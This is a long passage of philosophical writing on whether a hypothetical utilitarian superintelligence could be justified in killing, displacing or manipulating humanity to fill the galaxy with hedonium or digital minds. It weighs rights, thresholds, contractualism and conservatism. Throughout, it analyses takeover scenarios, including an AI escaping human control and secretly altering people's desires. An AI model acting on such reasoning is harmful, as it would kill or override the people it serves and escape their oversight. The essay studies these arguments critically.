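Negative utilitarianism wouldn't save the humans in Bostrom's example, since the hedonium contains no suffering and the preserve would probably contain some. But as Knutsson points out, negative utilitarianism opposes replacements that increase both happiness and suffering, while traditional utilitarianism requires them if happiness increases more than suffering.

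### Utilitarian replies when the killer is a superintelligence

Utilitarians have often responded to smaller cases, such as the doctor who could kill one patient and use her organs to save five others. Knutsson considers whether three of their usual replies also work when everyone is killed.

One reply is that the killing would not be so objectionable. Knutsson quotes the utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who imagines a starry sky where every light is a blissful robot and invites us to rejoice with those who will one day take our place. Tännsjö may have had a peaceful, gradual replacement in mind, since Knutsson knows of no passage where Tännsjö endorses killing. Knutsson thinks killing is least objectionable when it prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone about to murder people. To him, creating more happiness does not seem a sufficient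 reason for such a serious act.

The superintelligence makes this reply harder to assess. People who propose mass killing for the greater good are usually wrong about the good, so we might be horrified by the risk of error. But if the killing still seems wrong when we stipulate that the superintelligence is right, something else must explain our reaction. A utilitarian could answer that our intuitions don't respond to stipulations, and that nobody can imagine 10^45 lives. That is a reasonable worry about Convert, but it is less convincing about Suboptimal Paradise, where we don't have to imagine a huge gain.

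A more common reply is that killing everyone would hardly ever be optimal in practice. Knutsson lists several considerations that support this reply. Even an agent that cares only about total well-being has tactical reasons to accommodate what others want. If similar agents elsewhere in the universe tend to make similar choices, its decision is also some evidence of how they will treat whatever it values. And an attempt to use AI to replace humanity might fail and create vast suffering instead of happiness. Knutsson finds it plausible that a careful, peaceful approach to AI would be best on utilitarian grounds.

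With Bostrom's numbers, this reply is stronger than it may sound, because Preserve gives up only about one part in a hundred billion of the total. Preserve therefore has the higher expected value if attacking the humans increases the chance of losing all the hedonium by more than 10^-11, perhaps because they fight back or because some distant civilization won't cooperate with a machine that exterminated its makers. A machine that has only recently escaped human control would be foolish to ignore even a risk that small.

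But the protection may be temporary, because once the machine is secure, the additional risk could fall below 10^-11, and the machine could then convert the Milky Way. Knutsson also writes that killing us might be useful to an AI with utilitarian values, which could use our bodies as raw material or fuel, or kill us to stop us from interfering with its plans. He thinks one can argue that some future agent will be confident enough in such an AI for the killing to be optimal. The reply that "it would never be optimal in practice" is least reassuring when the agent is a superintelligence that calculates reliably.

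Utilitarians also say that people should not decide such things by calculation. R. M. Hare and others held that the right act is the one with the best results, but that we usually get better results by following moral rules and developing a decent character. Knutsson objects that killing everyone could still be the right act on this view, even if a good person would never do it. The best dispositions also vary between agents. A president or dictator might do best to be prepared to kill in extreme circumstances, and calculating seems most appropriate when the stakes are vast.

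The reasons for following rules come mostly from human weaknesses. We have little time and information, we favor ourselves, and we are good at convincing ourselves that a convenient killing serves the greater good. Bostrom's machine is stipulated to have none of these weaknesses, so it has much less reason to follow rules. But the people who build it have them, and they can't easily check whether the machine is as reliable as they hoped. Even if they are utilitarians, they might do well to build one that won't kill. This reason for caution about machines disappears if the machine really is reliable.

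Some consequentialists judge an act by whether it complies with the best rules, rather than by its own results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* reports that supporters expect this indirect consequentialism not to license killing innocent people for a better outcome. Whether it does depends heavily on who the rules are for. A general ban on killing may be the best rule for a society of humans to accept, but the best rule for reliable superintelligences could well contain an exception for cases like Convert.

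### Containers of value

Perhaps utilitarians go wrong earlier, in how they think about people. If pleasure is the only thing that matters, people seem to be interchangeable containers for it. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons." Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, distinguishes several versions of this objection and argues that the best form of utilitarianism avoids them all.

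In one version, someone dies in the prime of life and a marginally happier person takes their place. Most of us don't think this would be good. Chappell suggests that utilitarians can agree, by holding that death is bad both because it prevents future happiness and because it thwarts people's plans and projects. This answer covers replacements that bring a small gain, including some versions of Suboptimal Paradise, but not Convert, because no ordinary account of thwarted plans will make each human death as bad as the loss of more than 10^35 hedonium lives.

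Another version of the objection is that utilitarians care about pleasure instead of people. Someone with this attitude would relieve Bob's agony only because the universe would then contain less pain, and would see the benefit to Bob as incidental. Chappell agrees that this attitude is perverse, but thinks utilitarians can reject it by holding that pleasure is good because it is good for the person who feels it.

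Chappell thinks the most serious version concerns interchangeability. In one example, Connie has enough antidote to save only one of two poisoned people. She feels completely indifferent because total well-being will be the same either way, as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. She seems to be making a moral mistake. According to Chappell, Connie has only one basic desire, for as much well-being as possible, and sees each victim as a means to it. She should instead have a separate desire for each person's good. These desires would be equally strong, so she would be torn rather than indifferent. Whomever she saved, she would have reason to regret the other person's death for that person's sake.

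*Constitutive Instrumentality* (Chappell 2018) quotes Seth Lazar, who thinks this criticism of Connie attacks a straw man. He argues that aggregate well-being just is everybody's individual well-being taken together, so nobody could value the whole for its own sake and the parts only as means. But Chappell's first paper has an example in which someone seems to do this. If you are offered an equally pleasant massage for either foot, you probably don't care which you get. You want the pleasure, and the pleasure in your left foot matters only as a part of it. It would be disturbing if a machine thought of human beings in the same way.

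In a later post, *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell argues that we fully respect the separateness of persons only if we add up harms to different people, so that torturing five people is five times as bad as torturing one. On this view, caring about each person separately is compatible with trading people off against each other, and may even require it.

Suppose the machine follows Chappell's advice. It has 8 billion separate desires, one for the good of each living human. It can't have similar desires for the hedonium beings before it creates them, because there is nobody in particular to refer to. Chappell admits that concern for merely possible people has to be impersonal in a sense, "for the sake of the world, perhaps." So the machine should feel differently about humans than about hedonium. But this doesn't change how much good each option produces. If the machine maximizes,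 it will still kill everyone, though it will have a separate reason to regret each death.

Chappell claims only that utilitarians need not treat people as mere means, and allows that critics may still think the theory recommends the wrong acts. In a note, Chappell also leaves open whether we should prefer benefiting actual people to creating new, happier ones. The container objection therefore identifies an attitude that utilitarians should avoid, but someone who wants to forbid Convert has to dispute the utilitarian verdict.

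### The right not to be killed

The most familiar objection to killing people and replacing them is that people have a right not to be killed, which constrains how anyone may bring about a better outcome. In *War and Massacre*, Nagel describes someone who believes he could end a campaign of terrorism by wiping out a village with bombs. He is sure that this would do more good than harm but still suspects that he shouldn't do it. Nagel sees this as a conflict between utilitarian reasons, which are primarily about what will happen, and absolutist reasons, which are primarily about what one is doing.

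The constraint against killing is a person-affecting reason because it rests on what the killing does to each victim. But it is not a person-affecting theory of value, since it doesn't tell us which outcomes are better, and even someone who holds the total view can accept it. We can see the difference by varying who does the killing. In the table, the machine tries to bring about the best outcome according to either a narrow view or the total view, and in the second case it is also under an absolute constraint against killing.

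| Case | Narrow view of outcomes | Total view with a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The machine can kill everyone and make hedonium | must not | must not |
| Radiation will kill everyone unless the machine blocks it, and the machine could then make hedonium | must block it | should let it happen |
| Another machine will kill everyone unless this one kills an innocent engineer | must kill the engineer | must not |
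| A launch will kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years | may launch | must not |

The last two rows support the constraint if we think nobody may sacrifice people for others in this way, though many people will hesitate about the engineer. The radiation case shows a serious gap in the constraint. A machine that thinks hedonium is better, and is only forbidden to kill, has a reason to let humans die whenever something else threatens them. It wouldn't deflect an asteroid or cure a plague. We could add a duty to rescue people, but such duties normally give way to gains much smaller than a galaxy of euphoric minds. Someone who wants the machine to care whether humans survive, and not just to avoid killing them, also needs a view about outcomes.

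### Does failing to create people count as a disaster?

Few philosophers want the constraint to hold no matter what. Cook (2017) explains in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* that perhaps the most common criticism of absolute constraints is that they let catastrophes happen when only a violation could prevent them. Moderate deontologists respond by adding a threshold. Johnson illustrates their position with two cases. Killing a healthy person to save five dying patients is wrong, but killing an innocent bystander to save millions is permissible. In another article, Cook defends this view against Saul Smilansky, who thinks that a theory with such an exception is pluralist rather than deontological.

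In *Deontology at the Threshold*, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander describes killing above the threshold as "permissible or mandatory". If Convert passes the threshold, Convert is optional if killing becomes merely permissible, but if killing becomes mandatory, the machine has to kill everyone, as it would under plain utilitarianism.

For humans, thresholds are mostly theoretical, since hardly anyone ever has to choose between killing one person and losing a million. A superintelligence that can settle galaxies may face stakes above any normal threshold all the time. Suppose killing is permissible when it prevents losses *t* times as great as the loss to the victims, and let each happy life that never begins count as *w* of a death. Convert passes if

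10^45 × *w* > *t* × 8 × 10^9.

If the threshold *t* is a million lives for each person killed, *w* only has to exceed 8 × 10^-30. Raising *t* to a trillion raises that figure only to 8 × 10^-24. So a higher threshold won't protect the humans if non-creation counts as a loss at all. To protect them, the moderate deontologist has to say that non-creation doesn't count toward the threshold.

There is a good case that the absence of better-off possible beings is not a disaster, because it has no victims. The disasters in the literature do have victims. Alexander writes about saving people from death or torture, and Johnson's Janik kills the bystander to save millions of people who would otherwise die, whereas the machine would save nobody. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) mentions a third child she could have had but didn't. It is hard to see that child's absence as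 even a small disaster, and 10^45 such absences would still have no victims.

The main difficulty is that some disasters without obvious victims seem bad enough to count. Suppose a virus would harmlessly make everyone infertile, so that humanity would die out within a century or so. If Janik could stop it only by killing one innocent carrier, many moderate deontologists would probably let him. They might appeal to the loss to living people, billions of whom want children or want humanity to continue. But someone who permits the killing mainly for the sake of future generations accepts that failing to create people can help justify killing, and then needs a further argument to deny the same of failing to create hedonium.

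A threshold that counts only losses somebody suffers still counts misery, because a miserable being exists and suffers. Preventing such a life can therefore help to justify a killing. If *t* is a million, killing 8 billion people would be permissible to prevent 8 × 10^15 lives, each as bad for the one who lives it as a killing is for its victim. Those lives would be only 8 in a billion of the preserve's possible inhabitants. The threshold does help, since far smaller amounts were enough under the simple debit and misery calculations. The machine may also have other ways to prevent the misery, such as intervening when somebody's life goes badly. Most moderate deontologists would insist on trying that before killing everyone.

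### Complaints from those who never exist

Contractualism offers a principled reason for leaving the hedonium beings out. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, emphasize two limits on the grounds for rejecting a principle. Impersonal values don't count by themselves, and only individuals' reasons count, so people can't combine their complaints into a bigger one.

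The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom they quote, applies this to possible people. To wrong someone is to fail to take their interests into account. If we follow a principle that lets us not create a certain person, that person will never exist to bear any burden, so nobody can demand a justification. Each of the 8 billion has an excellent reason to reject a principle that allows Convert, because they would die. If the machine follows a principle that forbids Convert, there are no hedonium beings to object.

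The argument also avoids the problem with the galaxy of agony. If the machine created those miserable minds, they would exist and bear terrible burdens, so they could reject any principle that permitted creating them. A narrow view based only on who is worse off has much more trouble explaining why creating them would be wrong.

One objection is that we can wrong people without burdening them, for instance by acting negligently when luckily nobody gets hurt. If wronging someone doesn't require an actual burden, perhaps it doesn't require an actual person either. Finneron-Burns replies that wronging requires a standpoint, a set of characteristics and interests that somebody could occupy, and that existence is not an interest that belongs to a standpoint.

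Others argue that never existing is as bad for someone as living a neutral life, so missing out on a happy life would be a burden. Beard and Kaczmarek think this view risks moral paralysis. Almost any principle affects who will exist, so countless possible people would always have strong reasons to reject it.

Beard and Kaczmarek prefer an argument based on Parfit's idea that a happy life can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. Parfit thought that the No Complainants Claim, on which an act can't be wrong unless it wrongs somebody, describes only the part of morality concerned with not treating people badly, and that we also have reasons of benevolence to do what is good for people. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that we could owe a justification to those we fail to benefit, including those we never create, because we would be ignoring the interests they have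 in the outcome where they exist and are glad to be alive.

Finneron-Burns also argues that existence is a precondition for having interests and can't itself be an interest. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that it is clearly in somebody's interest not to have a miserable life, so what matters is the kind of life a person would lead rather than existence itself. This seems right, but a contractualist can accept it and still note that a person with a miserable life will exist to complain about it, while a happy person who is never created won't exist to complain about missing out.

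Beard and Kaczmarek allow that claims to be better off than one would otherwise have been could take some priority over claims to a good life that would otherwise never begin. When we were adding up well-being, this priority had to be astronomical to save the humans. Under contractualism it can be modest, because we don't add up the 10^45 claims. We compare one human's complaint about being killed with one hedonium being's complaint about not existing. If the hedonium being's life would be ten times as good as what the human would lose, giving the human's claim slightly more than ten times the weight is enough.

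The machine might still get around a fixed priority by planning fewer beings with vastly longer and better lives, each of whom would have a stronger claim. Contractualists who rule out existential claims don't have this problem. Refusing to add up complaints has a drawback for both kinds of contractualist, since Janik can then no longer justify killing the bystander by pointing to the number of people he saves. Contractualists can allow some adding up to accommodate him and still forbid Convert, as long as they deny that the never-created have complaints. Only those who accept both existential claims and adding up face the original problem again.

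Beard and Kaczmarek admit that their arguments don't show that a contractualist must give possible people claims. They consider denying such claims a legitimate position, and compare it to presentism and actualism. Like presentism, this position leaves most of the Milky Way's possible human population unprotected, so any complaint about a future without them has to come from people alive now.

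## Displacement without killing

A superintelligence that respects the right not to be killed can still make room for better-off beings. It could get humans to stop having children, take resources they now use, or take resources they might one day have used. All three are forms of displacement, which means taking existing individuals' resources or future, without killing them, for the sake of others. The first infringes a claim to have children, the second a claim to keep what one lives on, and the third a claim to distant matter that nobody holds yet.

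The machine could spare everyone's life and still produce almost as much well-being. Suppose it converts the rest of the Milky Way at once but leaves the solar system alone for 120 years, until a last, childless generation has died. If hedonium lasts for a trillion years, the delay takes up about one part in eight billion of that time. The total view still favors killing, because the delay would lose as much well-being as 10^24 hedonium lives contain, or more than a hundred trillion lives for each person spared. But anyone who accepts a constraint against killing and otherwise wants the best outcome can choose displacement and still get almost all the well-being that Convert would produce.

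### Children, livelihoods and distant stars

The claim to keep what one lives on is probably the strongest of the three, because denying it can amount to killing. Knutsson mentions an AI that ignores people and uses up the resources they need, so that they starve. It would be odd to say that a machine merely displaced people if it surrounded the sun with solar collectors and let the Earth freeze. The claim is weaker when survival isn't at stake, and compensation may satisfy it. For example, the machine could take half the world's farmland and deliver more food than the land ever grew. If only well-being matters, people who are fully compensated have no remaining complaint, but a farmer whose family has worked the same valley for centuries might still object to losing it.

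The next claim is to have children. Many people want children more than anything they own, and preventing births by force would also interfere with their bodies. But the claim must have limits. If the human population grew by 1 percent a year and could spread fast enough, it would rise from 8 billion to the preserve's 10^24 in about 3,300 years, so an unlimited right to have children would amount to a right to the galaxy's resources. A right to replace oneself would require only enough resources for 8 billion people.

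A right to one child per couple would not sustain humanity, because each generation would be half the size of the one before. According to *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025), the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to survive may be anywhere from 150 to 40,000 people. Even if every couple had one child, humanity would fall below 40,000 in 18 generations, or about 540 years, and below 150 in 26 generations.

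The claim to distant matter seems weakest. Nobody lives in other galaxies or depends on them, so the claim has to rest on what existing people could gain from them later. They could gain something real, since the sun won't last forever and someone who hopes to live for trillions of years will need energy from other stars. But dividing the Milky Way equally would give each of the 8 billion about twelve stars, and dividing everything in Keep equally would give each more than a trillion. The first extra star might add billions of years to somebody's life, but it is hard to see what the trillionth would add. The argument that whoever owns the machine owns whatever it reaches would favor the few people who built it over everyone else.

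These claims give humans a fairly good case for the solar system and perhaps some spare stars, but a much weaker one for the whole Milky Way.

### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should bring about its own extinction by gentle means. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If a relatively small sacrifice on our part would make life much better for future generations, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist.
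2. We will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives.
3. Resources are finite, and those that support humans could do more good by supporting artificial beings.
4. Human extinction need not cost existing people much.
5. So once we can create such beings, we should engineer our extinction and leave them our resources.

Shiller calls premise 1 the Future Beneficence Principle. He defends it by comparing it to a principle many people accept, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves if future generations would lose far more than we gain. It seems wrong to worsen global warming for profit. Given the non-identity problem, the explanation can't be that we make particular people worse off, so it must be that we choose a lower level of well-being over a higher one. Shiller infers that we should also choose the higher level when doing so requires a sacrifice.

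One could reply that we must not make the future worse than it is already on course to be, but need not make it better. He answers that when the future depends so heavily on our choice, it may have no course independent of that choice. He also points out that most major policies have both good and bad effects on the far future. If we had strong reasons not to harm future people and no reasons to benefit them, the bad effects would rule out nearly every such policy.

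Premise 2 assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness. It also assumes that we could fairly easily leave out the faults that evolution gave us, such as aging, unfulfillable desires and cruelty. If some imperfection makes a life better, designers could include the right kind in the right amount. Shiller admits that we might instead try to perfect human beings, but expects starting from scratch to be easier. Human bodies would also still need a lot of land and food.

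He defends premise 4 by ruling out force and suicide. Humanity could dwindle over several generations, and the last people would have their artificial progeny for company. He claims only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing" to do, not that it is obligatory, and he allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave each person free to have natural children.

Person-affecting views disagree with him at different points.

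| View | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| Presentism, necessitarianism | 1, because the artificial beings are extra |
| Narrow view that counts miserable extra lives but not happy ones | 1, but it may still favor replacement in order to prevent human misery |
| Actualism | 1, unless we are in fact going to create the artificial beings |
| Strict priority for the living | 1, if extinction costs existing people anything at all |
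| Contractualism without claims for the never-created | 1, if it is meant as a duty |
| Wide views | none, unless extinction would cost existing people a great deal |

Denying premise 1 has a drawback for presentists and necessitarians, because they must usually deny the principle about global warming too. Shiller thinks the view that we owe little to future generations is extreme and has few adherents. A view that counts only misery handles global warming better, because it can condemn warming that makes people's lives miserable while denying any duty to create happier people. But Shiller's point about mixed effects is a serious problem for that view, because it doesn't let other people's happiness offset the misery.

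Wide views support premise 1 for the same reason they imply that Clare should wait two months before conceiving. A human child and a better-off artificial one are like the two children she could have. These views favor replacing the current humans in St Jules's example even though those humans die early, and the case for replacement is stronger if everyone lives out a full life.

That leaves premise 4. Many people want children, and many want humanity to continue, so they could lose a lot from extinction even if nobody dies early. People who would hate to see humanity end won't choose to end it, so someone would have to force or manipulate them. Those who do choose it freely probably lose little. So the premise is plausible mainly when people agree with the conclusion.

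The argument also works better for one crowded planet than for a galaxy. If artificial beings already have the rest of the Milky Way, giving them the solar system raises their number by one part in a hundred billion and need not make any of them better off. Whether this greatly improves the well-being of future generations depends on whether we consider their total well-being or how well off each being is, and Shiller deliberately leaves that open. He also says that if humans add valuable diversity, we could keep a token number of them in small communities, which would be a much smaller preserve than Bostrom's.

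Tännsjö reaches a similar conclusion by comparing humanity to an individual. In a passage that Knutsson translates, he writes that it is good for each of us to step down eventually, because new generations can see the world with fresh eyes. He then imagines genetically improved people, and later AIs, who are wiser and more peaceful than we are and live far better lives. He thinks it is clear that humanity should step down for them too. But when old people make room for the young, the young usually exist already, so their gain counts even on a narrow view. Tännsjö's successors don't exist yet, and they won't be deprived of anything if we never create them.

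### Dying out by choice

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad insofar as it causes suffering or involuntary early death. According to equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad. According to further-loss views, being extinct is bad too, because of the happiness, knowledge or art that will never exist. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though almost all of them reject killing as a way to bring it about.

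The difference is clearest when nobody dies early. Torres imagines a superintelligence that convinces everyone that having children is wrong, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. If it uses good arguments and no coercion, equivalence theorists have no objection. Narveson concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes."

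Narrow views support Narveson's position. As in Parfit's case of the thousand-year lives, existing people get what they chose, and the descendants who never follow are merely possible. The only objection available on a narrow view is to what the last generation goes through. Torres suggests that knowing humanity is ending could cause a despair that ordinary disasters do not. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler similarly argues that many people would become detached from much of what gives their lives value. David Benatar, who thinks it is wrong to have children, allows that creating some new people might be justified if it spared the last generation great misery. But a superintelligence could probably make the last humans comfortable, which would remove most of this objection.

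A narrow view also has trouble explaining why people should be free to choose whether to have children. Suppose the machine secretly removes people's wish for children instead of arguing with them. If they are just as happy without children, and all their remaining wishes come true, it is hard to show that they are worse off. Most of us would still object because we think people have a right to make up their own minds, but that right, like the right not to be killed, has to be added to the narrow view.

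Believing in a further loss doesn't necessarily help humans either. On the total view, an empty universe would be a terrible loss, but hedonium would more than make up for it. Torres notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life." Under that definition, a superintelligence could destroy our species and still count as humanity, so humanity would not have gone extinct.

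Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to prevent extinction. But if climate change or incurable viruses were about to end humanity, they would want conscious or rational robots to inherit that value. They also discuss Murphy's objection to the idea that we should perpetuate humanity because human life contains such great benefits. If descendants who are no longer human could have more of those benefits, the same idea might justify our extinction. A further loss is therefore a reason to favor humans over their successors only if the successors couldn't have what would be lost.

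### Loyalty to one's own species

Partiality to human beings and the wish to keep valuable things that already exist could both account for a loss of this kind. People often confuse them with person-affecting reasons because all three favor the humans when a machine threatens to replace everybody, but in other cases they support different choices.

| Case | Person-affecting reasons | Partiality to humans | Wish to keep what exists |
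|---|---|---|---|
| Humans freely die out, and happier minds follow | little against it | against it | against it |
| A machine kills an alien people to make room for happier humans who don't exist yet | against it | not against it, perhaps in favor | against it |
| A machine replaces a beautiful, lifeless canyon with a finer one | nothing against it | nothing against it | against it |

In *The Human Prejudice* (Williams 2008), the philosopher Bernard Williams defends partiality toward human beings on the grounds that they are important to us. He doesn't claim that they are important from the point of view of the universe, since he thinks the universe has no point of view. When we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without asking how rational or self-aware each of them is. Critics call this a prejudice like racism. Williams replies that racists who have to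 justify themselves fall back on false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without further support.

To test this loyalty, he imagines that benevolent aliens arrive, knowing much more than we do about running a peaceful society. They find that cultural autonomy makes societies unstable, so they plan to painlessly remove our prejudices, along with some of our cultural peculiarities. This would be displacement without killing, and the aliens might be right that everybody would be better off. He then supposes the aliens decide that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. He asks, "Which side are you on?" People who resisted would be appealing to loyalty to their species, much as members of a threatened culture appeal to loyalty to their culture.

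Singer answers that he would be on "the side that does what is right" (quoted in Grau 2016, *A Sensible Speciesism?*). He considers loyalty to one's species a tribal instinct, like loyalty to one's race. This is the main objection to partiality. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu adds that species membership is arbitrary because it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He thinks we probably wouldn't be very bothered if we discovered that half of our neighbors were made of silicon.

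Grau replies that loyalty to humanity depends on the everyday concept of a human being, not the biological one, and that the silicon neighbors would count as human under the everyday concept. This answers Savulescu but weakens partiality as an argument against replacement. If silicon neighbors can count as human, so might artificial children who grew up in human families, and loyalty to humanity would be no reason to oppose a future full of them. It would still be a reason to oppose hedonium, which has no families, language or culture.

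Singer's objection is harder to answer. It assumes that we can work out what is right without relying on our loyalties, which Williams denies. But Williams's argument shows at most that loyalty to one's species is a coherent moral idea, and he acknowledges that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence. Grau defends Williams but declines to say how much being human should count, which matters a great deal when there are 10^45 happy beings on the other side. Loyalty is also a reason only for members of the group, so it applies to the people who write the machine's instructions but not obviously to the machine.

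### Keeping what already exists

The remaining reason is a bias that the philosopher G. A. Cohen describes in *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011). It favors keeping something valuable even when we could replace it with something of greater value, and it doesn't depend on whose side anyone is on. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. The farmer from earlier might want to keep the valley for either reason, even if the machine offers a better valley. Cohen also considers the idea that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything. A review of the book that contains his essay, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other*, describes the bias as not absolute, so a large enough gain could presumably justify a replacement.

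In a passage that Torres quotes, Scheffler says there is "a conservative dimension of valuing," since valuing something is closely connected to wanting it to last. We value singing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes, which would all disappear with humanity. This gives us a reason to regret dying out by choice, even if everyone involved is content and happier beings take over.

One objection is that this may be status quo bias, a tendency to prefer whatever happens to exist. If the galaxy had been full of hedonium from the start, the same attitude would favor keeping it that way over creating humans. Conservatives might accept this result, but it shows that their reason doesn't depend on anything special about humans. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) tries to avoid the problem by proposing that certain properties of a thing directly warrant conserving it. A defender of this proposal would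 have to explain which properties of humanity do this and why hedonium lacks them.

Other explanations of the conservative attitude make it less distinctive. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that consequentialists can account for many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as valuable for its own sake. Humanity's long history would then count in favor of Preserve, but enough hedonium could still outweigh it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the fact that people become attached to things in their lives and that severing these attachments is painful. This makes the reason person-affecting again. It would protect humanity only while people are attached to it, and the last humans might be at least as attached to their artificial children.

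Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, defends a third kind of explanation, which he calls object-affecting conservatism. If objects can matter in something like the way individuals do on a person-affecting view, replacing a culture or a species might be objectionable even when it is worse for no person. This view fits Scheffler's examples well, but whether the objection could outweigh the value of a galaxy of euphoric minds depends on how much such objects matter.

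Conservatism also offers less guidance on how much of the universe humans should have. A few billion people on Earth could keep singing and friendship going. Leaving them the whole solar system would take up only one part in a hundred billion of the matter in the Milky Way. A conservative could reasonably insist on that, but the other stars contain no human culture to conserve, so giving humans the rest of the galaxy would need a different justification.

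## When the better-off beings already exist

The person-affecting case against Convert depends on the hedonium beings being merely possible. Once they exist, the machine's later actions can be better or worse for them too, so presentism and necessitarianism must both count their interests. A machine that is not permitted to sacrifice humans for better-off beings in one step might therefore be permitted to do so in two, by first creating the beings and then favoring them over humans.

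### A harmless step and a costly one

Suppose 8 billion humans live on a modest supply of energy and have a large reserve that they plan to use later. There is also some spare energy that no human will ever want. At step one, the machine uses the spare energy to create a trillion digital minds with pleasant lives, which takes nothing from anybody. At step two, it decides who gets the reserve. The figures in the table are invented.

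| | Each of 8 billion humans | Each of a trillion minds | Sum for humans | Sum for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minds created | 100 | never exists | 8 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^11 |
| Minds exist, humans get the reserve | 100 | 50 | 8 × 10^11 | 5.1 × 10^13 |
| Minds exist, minds get the reserve | 20 | 1,050 | 1.6 × 10^11 | 1.05 × 10^15 |

On a presentist view that adds up well-being, only the humans count before step one. Creating the minds leaves each human at 100, so the machine may create them. Before step two the minds also exist, so they count too. Giving them the reserve lowers each human's well-being by 80, a total loss of 6.4 × 10^11, and raises each mind's by 1,000, a total gain of 10^15. The gain is about 1,600 times the loss, so the machine has to hand over the reserve. The humans each end up at 20, although the machine never gave any weight to a merely possible being. Necessitarianism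 gives the same result, because at step two the minds exist whichever option the machine picks.

The humans can foresee this, but whether that helps them depends on how the machine assesses step one. If it considers only the immediate effects, step one counts as harmless. If it predicts its own later choice, a hard person-affecting view forbids step one, because creating the minds will take existing people from 100 to 20. But a soft view allows existing people to lose out when the new lives are good enough. Creating the minds is then optional, but once they exist, the machine must give them the reserve. The humans therefore lose something that the view would never have required them to give up for merely possible beings.

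Even with perfect foresight, a hard view also provides no objection to step one if step two is far enough away. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom note that creating such minds would change which humans are born later. Suppose humans live ordinary lifespans and step two comes two centuries after step one. The people who then lose the reserve would not have existed if the machine had created no minds, so step one is not worse for any of them.

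Bostrom's preserve has the same structure. Once the 10^56 happy beings in the other galaxies exist, the Milky Way is the reserve. If its matter could lengthen each of their lives by one part in a hundred billion, the combined gain would be worth 10^45 lives, which is what Convert originally offered. Most of them might be too far away to use it, but one neighboring galaxy would be enough, since its 10^45 inhabitants might each live twice as long. A narrow view that adds up well-being could therefore forbid Convert at the start and require the machine to dismantle the preserve later. If the machine foresees this, it has a person-affecting reason to choose Keep instead.

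### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick raised a problem for utilitarians by imagining utility monsters, who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than the people who make it lose. Utilitarianism seems to require us all to sacrifice ourselves to the monster, which Nozick thought unacceptable. Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human lives, but that a large enough population raises the same problem without any such life.

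Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" instead of "utility monster", which they consider a pejorative term for someone who might simply have a very good life. They distinguish super-beneficiaries, who have more at stake than humans, from super-patients, whose interests count for more because they have a higher moral status than humans.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes many ways to build a super-beneficiary. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, each unit of energy would support 120 times as much life. Designers could also make pleasure more intense. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineered minds need not have this imbalance. If well-being consists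 of getting what one wants, designers could create minds with desires that are easily satisfied, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars.

Speed matters most for narrow views. A digital mind on faster hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. The extra years would go to a mind that already exists, so it could use up the whole reserve at step two without creating anybody.

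One critic, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, complains that the paper seems to confuse a being who outweighs a human individually with many beings who do so together. The distinction matters to anyone who compares claims one by one instead of adding them up. In the preserve, each distant being would gain a hundred-billionth of a life and each human would lose everything, so the humans have the stronger claims. But in the table, each mind gains 1,000 and each human loses 80, so comparing claims one by one doesn't help the humans.

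For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025, mostly researchers on digital minds, AI and philosophy, along with some professional forecasters. Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind, a computer system capable of subjective experience, would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then estimated how much of all digital minds' welfare, ten years after that mind's creation, would come from individual super-beneficiaries, here meaning minds with over 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The median answer was 7.5 percent and the mean 23.1 percent, but the most common answer was zero.

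The doubters mentioned technical barriers, the lack of a commercial motive and the possibility that welfare grows more slowly than computing power. Some questioned whether "1,000 times" makes sense here. Other respondents saw no reason why welfare would be capped near the human level, and another consideration on their side was that such minds would contribute either almost nothing or almost everything. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

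These answers offer humans little reassurance, because they cover only the first ten years and because digital minds could have a large collective welfare capacity if there were enough of them, even without large individual capacities. On the same assumptions, the median respondent expected digital minds to match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one.

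### Refusing to create them

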